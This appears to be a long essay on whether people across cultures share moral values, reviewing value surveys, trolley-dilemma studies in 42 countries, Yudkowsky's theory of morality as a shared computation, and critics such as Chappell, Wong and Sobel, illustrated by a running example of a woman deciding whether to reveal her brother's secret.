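The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has done the most to compare how people in different countries rank their values. He means something broader than moral values, since his list includes pleasure and success. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, distinguishes ten types of value and arranges them in a circle. Going round it, they are:

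- *universalism*, or concern for the welfare of everyone
- *benevolence*, or concern for the people one is close to
- *tradition*
- *conformity*
- *security*
- *power*
- *achievement*
- *hedonism*, or pleasure
- *stimulation*, or excitement and novelty
- *self-direction*, or thinking and choosing for oneself, which is next to universalism again

Adjacent types on the circle are easy to pursue together, while opposite types tend to conflict. Someone who takes a demanding promotion is pursuing achievement and probably power, but she will have less time for a sick brother. A man who always does what his neighbours expect will find it hard to live by his own ideas.

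To test this structure, researchers map the values, placing those with similar patterns of ratings close together. By 2001 they had done this separately in 47 cultures and had repeatedly found the same ten types. So people in different countries may rank the values differently but seem to agree about which ones go together.

Ana's conflict between honesty and loyalty hardly shows up on this circle, because Schwartz classes both as benevolence values. That grouping makes sense in general, since most loyal friends are also honest. But values that usually support each other can still clash, as when someone's partner asks a direct question.

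### Similar rankings in most countries

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared the values of people in 63 countries. Participants rated 56 or 57 specific values as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In 13 countries, the samples were representative or nearly representative of the country or one of its regions. Benevolence ranked highest on average, followed by self-direction and universalism, then security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power.

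The order was similar in most places. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each country's average ratings with the average for the other countries, and the mean correlation was 0.92. The lowest was 0.80, in Chile. The mean was 0.90 for samples of schoolteachers from 56 countries and 0.91 for samples of students from 54 countries.

Black African samples were the main exception. On average, their participants rated conformity highest of the ten value types and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. Their correlations with the worldwide order averaged 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. But African countries agreed closely with one another (0.92 and 0.94), which suggests that they share a different ranking. These results call for some caution because the ratings from several African samples, and from samples in Fiji and Thailand, did not clearly distinguish all ten types. Schwartz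 and Bardi acknowledge that rating abstract words on a complicated scale does not suit everyone.

Ratings can also correlate highly and still differ in ways that would matter in a conflict. For example, people in two countries might give these average ratings, which are invented.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Conformity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
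| Second country | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The correlation between the rows is 0.93, mainly because both countries rate power so low. Yet the first country ranks conformity third, while the second ranks it at the top. If a daughter wants to study music and her parents want her to study law, people in the two countries may well give her opposite advice. Similarly, Schwartz and Bardi found that the average ratings of teachers and students correlated at 0.93, but the two groups differed reliably on eight of the ten types.

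### Variation within countries and between them

Averages also hide disagreement among people in the same country. To find out how much of the variation in ratings is between countries, researchers compare how far each country's average is from the overall average with how far each person's rating is from their own country's average.

Suppose six people rate conformity at 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The overall average is 4.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 17.5. The share of that total that comes from differences between countries depends on which of the six people live in which country.

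| | First country | Second country | Variation between countries | Variation within countries | Share between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 7 | 1.5 | 16 | 9% |
| Sorted | 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 | 13.5 | 4 | 77% |

In the first row, the countries average 4 and 5. Each average is 0.5 from the overall average, so the variation between countries, counted once for each of the six people, is 6 × 0.5² = 1.5. Within each country, the squared distances from its average are 4, 0 and 4, so the variation within the two countries totals 16. In the second row, the same six ratings give averages of 3 and 6, so you can infer a lot about someone's values from their country.

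In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) compared value priorities across countries using three datasets, each of which measured values differently. The first covered about 42,000 students and teachers in 67 countries. The other two used representative samples, one of about 42,000 people in 19 European countries and one of about 85,000 people in 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and took this as evidence against strong claims about the power of culture.

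But countries can be similar on average even when the people in them disagree widely, as in the first row of the table. If real ratings look like that, Ana's nationality is a poor guide to her values, and she may differ from Tomas next door as much as from someone on another continent. Some of the variation within countries comes from people wavering from day to day, which mostly averages out when researchers compare countries. The share of variation that lies between countries may therefore slightly understate the importance of culture.

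### Fairness, purity and strangers

Agreement on a value can also depend on how broadly researchers define it. In another comment on the survey by Curry and colleagues, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which two people earned money together and one did three times as much work as the other. The harder worker thought a three-to-one split was fairer, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. Both cared about fairness, or at least appealed to it, but each favoured the split that paid them more.

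The revised moral foundations questionnaire separates these two ideas as proportionality and equality. To develop it, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, tried out the first items on 840 people in the United States and India, then tested a longer list on 3,902 people in 19 countries and kept 36 items. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a description of the societies that psychologists study most.)

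Purity was the moral foundation most closely related to cultural differences, and people in less Western societies endorsed it more. So a researcher who asks only about care and fairness may find more agreement between societies than one who also asks about purity.

Societies also differ in how much more people think they owe to those close to them than to strangers. *Moral Universalism* reports nationally representative surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries. It finds large differences within and between countries, and attributes them almost entirely to people's moral views about how to treat different kinds of relationship. This is closer to Ana's problem than a general rating of loyalty, because she has to decide how much more she owes her brother than his partner.

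### Trolley cases in 42 countries

Asking people in different countries to judge the same act tests more directly whether they share verdicts. An older survey cited by Curry and colleagues asked people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia about antisocial offences. Respondents generally agreed on which offences were worse and how much punishment each deserved. But most people have no reason to approve of such offences, whereas a sacrificial dilemma gives them some reason to approve of the act they are judging.

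*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports 70,000 people's answers to three such dilemmas, collected through a popular website. Two were the switch and footbridge cases. In the third, the *loop* case, a switch also diverts the trolley, but the side track curves back towards the five people, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one person standing there. Nobody has to push anyone, but the death is arguably a means of saving the five, as it is in the footbridge case.

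On average across countries, 81% of participants would sacrifice the one person in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Awad and colleagues conclude that basic mental processes probably explain this shared order better than local customs do. Earlier studies had often been too small to detect the difference between the switch and loop cases. Two of the 19 countries in one comparison had shown a slight difference in the opposite direction.

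The common order may depend on a minority of people in each country, while most people ignore the features of the dilemmas that produce it. In a country with exactly the average figures, 81% approve in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, so at least 30% must approve in the first but not the second. The other 70% could give the same answer to all three dilemmas, with 51% of the population always approving and 19% always refusing.

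Countries can also rank the cases in the same order but reach very different verdicts. Americans approved of the sacrifices much more often than people in China or Japan, although Asian countries also differed a good deal from one another. The gap in approval between the loop and footbridge cases varied more across countries than the gap between the switch and loop cases.

Suppose 65% of people in one country would push the man and 35% in another. Two people picked at random, one from each country, will disagree about 55% of the time (0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35). Two people from the same country will disagree about 46% of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). So even when the majorities in two countries take opposite sides, people can disagree with others in their own country almost as often as with people in the other one.

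Awad and colleagues suggest that part of the variation comes from *relational mobility*, how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Earlier research, mainly in Western countries, had found that people trust someone less if they approve of sacrificing one person for several. Where lost friends are hard to replace, people have more reason to avoid seeming untrustworthy. In the 23 countries for which the researchers had figures, relational mobility correlated with approval of the sacrifice at 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge. The relation held when they took account of wealth, religiosity and individualism.

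These correlations are strong, but they come mostly from a few Asian countries. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says it is too early to infer a clear causal link. If the explanation is right, countries may differ partly in what people are willing to say. Awad and colleagues allow for this, but they also think social pressure could change what people believe and make some options morally unthinkable.

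The sample was far from representative. Of the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Young, college-educated men may differ less from country to country than their neighbours do, which would make the world look more uniform than it is. The website was available in only ten languages, so visitors from Turkey, Vietnam or Hungary had to read about the trolley in a language other than their country's main one.

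The same team had earlier used the website to study how people thought self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable accidents. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) reported that people in most countries preferred saving more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Here too, people in different places tended to favour the same side but to different degrees. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries.

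Bence Bago and his collaborators (2022) ran a more controlled study, repeating earlier American experiments in 45 countries. In every cultural region they compared, people were more reluctant to approve of a sacrifice that required someone to use his own physical force. In Western countries, the use of force mattered more when the harm was intended, but the evidence for that pattern was inconclusive elsewhere. Unlike the website study, theirs found no strong link between a country's culture, as measured by individualism, and people's verdicts. The two results are compatible because relational mobility and individualism are different features of a culture.

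### Accidents and other people's minds

Online studies rarely reach people in small, traditional societies, where agreement about the distinction between deliberate and accidental wrongdoing seems weaker. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment* (2016), Clark Barrett and his collaborators compared how much this distinction mattered in eight such societies and two Western ones. It mattered in all ten, but to very different degrees and for different kinds of wrong. Awad and colleagues, who cite this study and a later one, go further and say that the distinction disappears in some small-scale societies.

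Suppose Ana keeps her promise but leaves a hospital letter on the kitchen table, and the partner reads it. In some societies her brother would readily forgive her because she didn't mean to betray him, while in others he might judge her almost as severely as if she had told. Both societies could agree that betraying a confidence is wrong and that loyalty matters more than honesty, so listing or ranking their values wouldn't reveal the difference.

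This is stronger evidence of variation than the trolley results, because the acts are more familiar and people differ in what they count as relevant. It still may not come from a basic difference in values. People who think nobody can really know what another person intended have a practical reason to judge by what happened. They might excuse an accident as readily as anyone else if they were sure it was one.

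### Different values or different beliefs

Beliefs about facts could explain other differences too. For example, people in some countries may be more likely to doubt that a man's body would stop the trolley, and the trolley website included no question about this.

It is sometimes hard to separate a belief from a value. Smith and Kurzban cite the Hindu prohibition on killing cows as a moral rule that has nothing to do with cooperation. Curry and colleagues reply that people may regard the cow as a mother, or feel gratitude for all that it provides. On this view, an Indian farmer and a Danish farmer might agree about what people owe their mothers and disagree only about cows. That is possible, but examining a cow would not settle their disagreement, because regarding a cow as a mother includes thinking that one owes it something.

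Ana's case contains a similar difficulty. Suppose someone says she should stay silent because her brother's partner isn't family until they marry. That could be a remark about local custom, which Ana might agree with, or a judgment that she owes little to a frightened person who has shared her brother's home for years.

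## Whether one moral computation underlies human judgment

Some moral differences might disappear if everybody knew the same facts and had longer to think. This possibility is central to a theory of morality that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and artificial intelligence researcher, published in 2008. He wanted to build a machine that does what is right, although people disagree about what that is and have often been wrong about it. He proposed that each person's moral judgments are attempts to work out the result of a vast mental computation, and he saw good reason to hope that most people's computations overlap.

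### A morality its owner can get wrong

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, argued that people who call an act right apply many tests at once, such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives. People can't list all their tests or say how they combine. The computation also includes every argument that would change their minds if they heard it, so their present values only approximate the ones they would hold after hearing all those arguments. Yudkowsky added that this works only to the extent that extrapolating someone's values in this way is coherent.

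He compared rightness to a quality that someone might see in groups of objects, the remainder when their number is divided by five. To her, 17 apples and 2 apples would look alike, because both leave a remainder of 2. Even if she had never heard of division, there would be a definite answer to whether 23 apples have the same quality (they don't, because they leave 3), and she could get it wrong if she looked too quickly.

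This is different from saying that whatever a person wants is right for her. Yudkowsky says that killing would not become right if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people. When he says "right," he means the result of the computation he uses now, and the pill would only cause something else to control his actions.

Some readers seemed to take the "computation" for a list of opinions, so in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) Yudkowsky compared a morality to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a short table of instructions. One such machine has only six states and two symbols, but the number of 1s it writes before stopping has 1,440 digits. Someone could read its whole table and have no idea what it would produce.

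Yudkowsky imagined a man called Bob who thinks abortion is wrong, and described several ways Bob could be mistaken about his own morality. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of. Confusion about consciousness may have led him to define a person in a way he would give up if he understood consciousness better. His Christian upbringing may still influence him, though he now rejects it as a guide. Or he may think that God decides what is right and has forbidden abortion, which Yudkowsky, an atheist, considers a mistake about what morality is. Similarly, Ana may be wrong about what her own values favour if she stays silent because she dreads a row but tells herself she is being loyal.

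On this theory, two people disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and at least one of them can be wrong about it. When Sally and Bob argue about whether abortion is right, both assume that their moralities are similar enough to give the same answer, so one of them must have worked it out incorrectly. If that assumption is false, they only think they disagree. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and one whose only goal is to make pencils will act differently, but neither is wrong about anything. Yudkowsky thought it extreme to say that two humans differ in this way.

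*By Which It May Be Judged* (2012) distinguishes three reasons why people might argue about what is fair. They may reason badly from the same principles, like someone who gets a division wrong. They may disagree about the facts, such as how many pies there are to share. Or they may use the word "fair" for different things, in which case they simply want different outcomes.

Tomas could disagree with Ana for any of these reasons. If he is wrong about whether the illness is infectious, a doctor could correct him. But if he gives honesty more weight than she does, we can't tell from their verdicts tonight whether one of them has misjudged weights that both would accept on reflection, or whether their computations really differ.

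### Chappell's objection

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this theory can't account for moral disagreement. If Bob's word "wrong" means "forbidden by Bob's morality", and his morality forbids abortion, then his claim that abortion is wrong is true. Sally would have no reason to deny it, but she plainly disagrees with him.

Yudkowsky replied that there may be plenty to dispute, because Bob has no direct access to what his own morality forbids. That is a good answer for real people, since none of them has finished thinking about morality. But Chappell explained in the comments under the post that he had meant a case in which Bob's morality really does forbid abortion. He thinks that Sally and Bob could disagree even then, and even if no argument would change their minds, and that denying this counts significantly against the theory.

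Chappell seems right about how people ordinarily speak. Suppose a slaveholder knew every fact, had heard every argument and still approved of slavery. Most people would still say that an abolitionist disagreed with him. But Chappell's alternative has a problem too. He thinks that morality consists of standards common to all fully reasonable agents, and that nothing further explains what makes an agent reasonable. A commenter, Carl, objected that this only moves the problem, since a brilliant machine that cared only about pencils would count as unreasonable more or less by definition. Chappell replied that explanations have to stop somewhere. He thinks that someone who expects the future to differ from the past because it has always resembled the past so far is unreasonable, even if she follows her own rules perfectly.

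He also pointed out that Bob may be too stubborn for any fact or argument to change his mind, even if his view of abortion contradicts other things he says. If Bob's morality is whatever he would accept after hearing everything, his stubbornness becomes part of it. Yudkowsky could avoid this by imagining a more reasonable Bob, but the result would then depend on what Yudkowsky counted as an improvement.

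Bob and Sally would reach opposite verdicts after unlimited reflection, whether they were disagreeing or merely wanting different things. For the question of how much morality people share, how often this would happen matters more than whether it counts as disagreement.

### From shared genes to shared verdicts

Yudkowsky expected it to be fairly rare because of what he called the psychological unity of humankind. The evolutionary part of the argument comes from the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, who also worked on the war dilemma. Larry D'Anna outlined it in a comment on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*. With the missing steps filled in, it goes as follows.

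1. A complex adaptation, such as the eye, needs many genes that work together.
2. Natural selection can build one only if nearly everyone in the species already has the genes that each new gene depends on.
3. So nearly all humans have the same complex adaptations, apart from some differences between the sexes.
4. Moral judgment depends on complex adaptations.
5. So nearly all humans have the same machinery for moral judgment.
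6. So people who knew all the facts and had heard all the arguments would mostly agree.

The second step depends on how sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes, and each person has an even chance of carrying each of them. A gene that is useful only alongside the other nine will benefit about one in 512 of its carriers, so natural selection will hardly favour it. But if 99% of people carry each of the other nine, the new gene will benefit about 91% of its carriers and can spread. Most inherited differences between people are therefore small changes to adaptations that everyone has.

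This is a good argument that people share the basic structure of their minds, as they share the structure of their eyes. It holds even if moral judgment involves several systems, since all of them could be universal. It also holds if people judge right and wrong with general abilities, such as working out what others intend, rather than a special moral faculty, because those abilities are complex adaptations too.

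But the same genes can produce very different adults. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, cited jockeys and sumo wrestlers, whose bodies differ so much partly because of how they eat. A honeybee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on its diet. Human brains learn a great deal as they slowly develop, so universal genes don't guarantee that adults have the same machinery for judging whether to break a promise.

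Even if people do share one moral computation, much more would be needed to show that they reach the same moral judgments. Most of the objections in the comments are about this last step.

### What shared machinery leaves open

D'Anna himself accepted that people may differ in empathy, as they differ in height. He thought that everyone has the equipment for empathy but that it influences some people more than others. This is a large concession, because that difference in influence could give Ana and Tomas different weights even if their equipment is the same.

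D'Anna hoped that argument would overcome such differences the way evidence overcomes differences in people's initial beliefs. Suppose one person thinks a claim is 100 times more likely to be false than true, and another thinks the reverse. If 20 independent pieces of evidence each double the odds in the claim's favour, together they multiply the odds by about a million. The sceptic now puts the odds at more than 10,000 to 1 in favour, and both people are practically certain. But this works only because they agree about how strongly each piece of evidence supports the claim. Ana and Tomas don't agree about what would show how much a promise counts.

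He also gave revenge as a real example. People seem to be born thinking it good to see their enemies suffer, but most now accept that revenge is wrong, including many from cultures that once celebrated it. "Most" may be an overestimate, but the example still suggests that argument can override an inborn inclination.

Experience could also give people different values. One commenter imagined a machine that makes copies of whatever object it receives. Two identical machines would pursue different goals if one were given a paperclip and the other a pencil. Human morality may also have parts that experience fills in, and the commenter suggested that this is why people from different cultures disagree about whether it is better to die with honour or live in disgrace. Another commenter, Steven, expected such differences to disappear once people learned about the cultures they could have grown up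 in. That might be true of people, but the machines would keep their different goals even after learning that they could have received other objects.

A commenter called Roko raised a related problem. Our feelings of approval and disgust evolved for situations our ancestors faced, so people must judge new questions by comparing them with old ones. Someone who likens abortion to killing a baby will oppose it, while someone who likens it to helping a member of her own group will support it. Yudkowsky asked why fully informed people with the same feelings would apply them differently. One possible answer is that they had different experiences before they became fully informed.

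Self-reference is a different kind of problem, because people might all have the rule "put my own family first" while "my" refers to a different person in each case. Ana's rule favours her brother. If the partner has a sister, the same rule leads her to side with the partner and want Ana to tell. But the two women needn't disagree about morality. Each can think the other is right to side with her own family, like the two flatmates who had promised the spare room to different friends. So self-reference is a stronger objection to the idea that everyone would want the same outcome than to the idea that everyone shares a morality.

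Finally, people's conclusions may depend on the order in which they hear arguments. Doug S., another commenter, said that if he and the Pope could exchange all their experiences, he would still be an atheist and the Pope would still be a Christian. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an argument for silence has a strength of 4 and an argument for telling has a strength of 5. If Ana simply compares them, telling wins by 1. But suppose that once she leans one way, she gives opposing arguments only half their strength:

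- If she hears the argument for silence first, the one for telling counts for only 2.5, and silence wins by 1.5.
- If she hears the argument for telling first, the one for silence counts for only 2, and telling wins by 3.

Ana hears the same arguments both times. Yudkowsky could say that giving opposing arguments half their weight is a mistake, which a better-informed Ana would correct. That is plausible for such a simple bias, but less plausible if the first argument changes what she cares about, because she may no longer see anything to correct.

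### What Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky claimed less than some of his critics assumed. He wrote in the same discussion that people usually underestimate their psychological unity and take the differences between present-day cultures too seriously, but he said he was not claiming that all humans would end up in the same moral frame of reference under any particular method of extrapolation. He suggested that if Archimedes had built a powerful AI, Archimedes might have thought that humanity's future depended on whether the AI followed the values of Syracuse or of Rome. Hardly anyone today could say how those values differed. The example is a fair warning against treating every current dispute as permanent, but people can also forget differences that were large.

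Yudkowsky also limited the claim to values that people would be willing to enforce on others. A commenter, Virge, had asked why moral computations shouldn't vary between people when sexual orientation does, even though people share nearly all their genes. Yudkowsky answered that he would not count his own heterosexuality among the values he would enforce, any more than his taste for pepperoni pizza. This limit makes agreement more likely, but people also disagree about what to enforce. Many of those who care most about purity think other people's sexual conduct is a public concern.

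Virge thought it was circular to say that everyone would accept the same moral computation if they knew enough and weren't defective. If researchers count anyone who still disagrees as defective, no amount of disagreement could refute the claim. Virge suggested looking instead for a best-fit morality, a compromise as close as possible to what well-informed people think. Such a compromise would exist even if their views varied widely, so finding one would not show that a single computation underlies those views.

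### Universal moral grammar

The comparison between morality and language describes in more detail how moral machinery could be shared but have different settings. The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser are the best-known recent defenders of a *universal moral grammar*. They argue that people unconsciously apply moral principles they can't state, as they do with rules of grammar.

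In Mikhail's account, someone who hears the footbridge case first works out what happened, in what order, and what caused what. She then separates the agent's goal from his means and from the side effects. Finally, she applies rules much like those of criminal law. Pushing the man is a deliberate assault used as a means of stopping the trolley, so a rule against assault forbids it. In the switch case, the death is a side effect, and another principle permits bad side effects if the good is greater and there is no better option.

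This would help explain the order of approval that all 42 countries in the website study shared. But a learned aversion to pushing people could explain much of the pattern. Mikhail also argues that young children distinguish intended from accidental harm with so little instruction that part of the knowledge must be inborn. Critics can answer that children get constant feedback about whom they have hurt and whether they meant to.

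Chomsky explained the variety of languages by supposing that universal principles contain *parameters*, like switches that a child's early experience sets. One parameter determines whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. Hauser suggested that moral principles have parameters too. All societies may forbid killing, for example, but differ about whom the rule protects and what excuses breaking it.

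If this is right, people share a computation at the level of principles, but learning more facts may not make their verdicts agree. An English speaker who learns everything about Japanese doesn't conclude that her own word order is wrong. Moral settings may be easier to change, because people argue about whom their rules should protect, and many societies have extended that protection to slaves and foreigners. But a setting is less like a parameter of grammar if argument can easily change it.

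The theory also needs some limit on what can be a parameter. Linguists have proposed parameters partly because one setting seems to explain several features of a language. For example, languages that put verbs after their objects also tend to put words like "in" and "from" after the noun. Without similar connections in morality, a theorist could explain any difference between societies by adding another parameter, such as one for how much intentions matter, and no difference would count against the theory.

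### More than one adequate morality

The philosopher David Wong, who gave the example of Confucius and the stolen sheep, also thinks that universal constraints allow moral variety, but for different reasons. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he defends *pluralistic relativism*, the view that several moralities are adequate but many are not. For Wong, a morality has to help people cooperate and guide them towards worthwhile lives. People are by nature partly selfish and unlikely to keep helping those who never help them, so an adequate morality must include some norm of returning favours. It must also be justifiable to the people who live under it without relying on falsehoods, which would exclude a morality that subordinates a group because of false beliefs about its members.

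These tests rule out many moralities, but Wong thinks more than one can pass. One may put individual rights first when they conflict with the good of a family or community, and another may put the family or community first. People who follow either could be fully informed and reason well. Yudkowsky's theory implies that these people have different computations, at least where such values conflict, while Wong's implies that they share constraints that do not determine how to rank those values.

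Wong supports this with what he calls *moral ambivalence*. Someone who has taken one side in a serious conflict of values may see how an equally reasonable and informed person could take the other, and so become less confident that her choice is the only correct one. Ana, for example, might choose to protect her brother and still understand how a decent sister could choose to tell.

This supports Wong's view but, as with parity, Ana could feel the same way if one answer was correct and she couldn't tell which. Wong has a better case when a disagreement persists between long traditions of careful thought whose members recognise each other's values. Even then, someone who believes in a single correct morality can say that people in both traditions still have more thinking to do.

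### Disagreement that survives information

Philosophers who expect people to agree under ideal conditions usually blame actual disagreements on ignorance, self-interest or poor reasoning. In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for evidence on this and argued that some disagreements don't seem to have any of these causes.

One of Doris and Plakias's main examples is the importance of honour among white men in the American South. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent employers across the United States letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version he had killed a man in a fight that began with an insult to his honour, and in the other he had stolen cars. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North to the killer, but not to the thief. Both groups had the same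 information about the killing, and Doris and Plakias see no reason to think that southerners reason worse.

Other factual beliefs might explain part of the difference. Nisbett and Cohen trace southern attitudes to herding communities where the law was weak and a man who ignored an insult might lose his animals. Someone who still believes that backing down invites attack has a practical reason to sympathise with the killer. But a southerner could accept that nobody will steal his cattle and still think he must respond to an insult.

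Doris and Plakias also discuss an older example from the philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied the moral views of the Hopi of Arizona in the mid-twentieth century. Brandt reported that Hopi children often broke the legs of captured birds in rough play, and that adults did not seem to object much. He looked for a factual belief that would explain this, but the people he asked knew that the birds felt pain. Critics reply that an outsider can easily miss what an act means to the people involved.

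No study of actual people can show whether they would agree or disagree after hearing every argument. If someone says that northerners and southerners disagree only because of ignorance, it is fair to ask what fact either group is missing.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky considered conflict within one person before he wrote about disagreement between people. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a very powerful AI should initially be guided by what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and were closer to who they wish to be. He called what one person would want under these conditions that person's *volition*. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to have box B.

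Yudkowsky described three ways it can be hard to extrapolate what someone wants. He called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

| | What it measures | Yudkowsky's example | An example for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spread* | How unpredictable the result is | You have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow | After a month's thought she may favour silence or telling, depending on whom she talks to |
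| *Muddle* | How far the person's wishes contradict each other | If you got a banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't you would complain | If she told, she would wish she had stayed silent, and if she stayed silent, she would wish she had told |
| *Distance* | How hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now | Fred would readily agree that he wants box B | She would readily agree to wait if she learned that her brother means to speak on Sunday |

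Ana is muddled only if she would reject whichever choice she made. Muddle differs from moral residue, which she could feel even if she thinks she chose correctly.

Yudkowsky's longest example of a conflict within one person is about murder. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve has to be stopped from hurting people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. He rates the distance as medium because the present Fred would need a good deal of persuading.

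This solution is convincing for Fred because he already disowns one side of his conflict, as Frankfurt's man disowns his urge to shout at a colleague. Ana doesn't disown loyalty or honesty, and becoming more like the person she wishes to be might make her care more about both. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can increase spread as well as reduce it.

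Yudkowsky proposed that when there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. Great distance should also count more heavily against telling people to do something than against warning them not to. He applied the same caution to disagreements between people, and wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60%. So the proposal doesn't assume that everyone would want the same thing. In the same essay, he said he thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying moral theory for people to find.

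Spread in the predicted results of Ana's reflection can have two sources. Her values may already determine the result, but nobody knows enough about her to predict it. Or her values may leave the answer open, so that she will partly create it when she decides. In the first case, a better prediction would help her find out what she values. In the second, a prediction might tell her what she will choose without giving her any reason to choose it.

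### Several ideal versions of one person

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, hoped that extrapolation would remove contradictions within each person and bring different people's values somewhat closer. But they left open which method to use, and whether it would lead each person to a unique set of final values.

The philosopher David Sobel has given reasons to doubt that it would. Suppose the best life for someone is the one she would choose if she fully understood every life open to her. She would then have to know what living each one is like. But some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives, and Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who has never learned what other lives are available. Someone who has already lived many other lives can't experience that life as the Amish person does. If she instead experiences the lives one after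 another, the earlier ones may affect how she responds to the later ones, so a different order could lead her to a different choice. She could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all together at the end, but it is hard to know what would make her reaction to all those memories the correct one.

Ana faces a similar problem, though she doesn't need to compare whole lives. Suppose she could spend a year with people whose families had revealed their illnesses against their wishes, and another with people whose partners had hidden a serious illness from them. She would learn something relevant from both. If she began with the first group, she might come to see privacy as the last thing a sick person controls, and find the second group's stories sad but bearable. If she began with the second, she might come to see secrecy as a kind of abandonment. Either way, she would end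 up with the same information, and she might be glad she had learned it in the order she did.

Asking an ideal version of Ana wouldn't settle which education was better, because each version would probably recommend the one that produced her. Asking the present Ana avoids this circularity but gives the final say to the person whose judgment the process was supposed to improve. She may also be torn about which kind of reflection to trust, as she is about what to do.

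Muehlhauser and Helm suggested that looking inside the brain may give a more definite answer. People's choices may be inconsistent because several valuation systems compete, even though one of them, the model-based system, has consistent values. This system evaluates an act by working out its likely results. If so, researchers could read a person's real values from that system and ignore the others. But a system that predicts results still needs some measure of how much each result matters. And if Ana's aversion to betraying a confidence comes from model-free learning, she may still endorse it on reflection, in which case ignoring it would leave out something she values.

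Ana's ideal versions would probably still agree about many things. None of them is likely to sell her brother's secret for £500 or pass it on as gossip, and all of them might want her to press him to speak before long. On those questions, the present Ana could be right or wrong, much as Yudkowsky supposed. But if equally good versions of her would answer the partner differently tonight, her morality does not determine a single answer to that question, so Tomas's answer can't be the same as hers or different from it.
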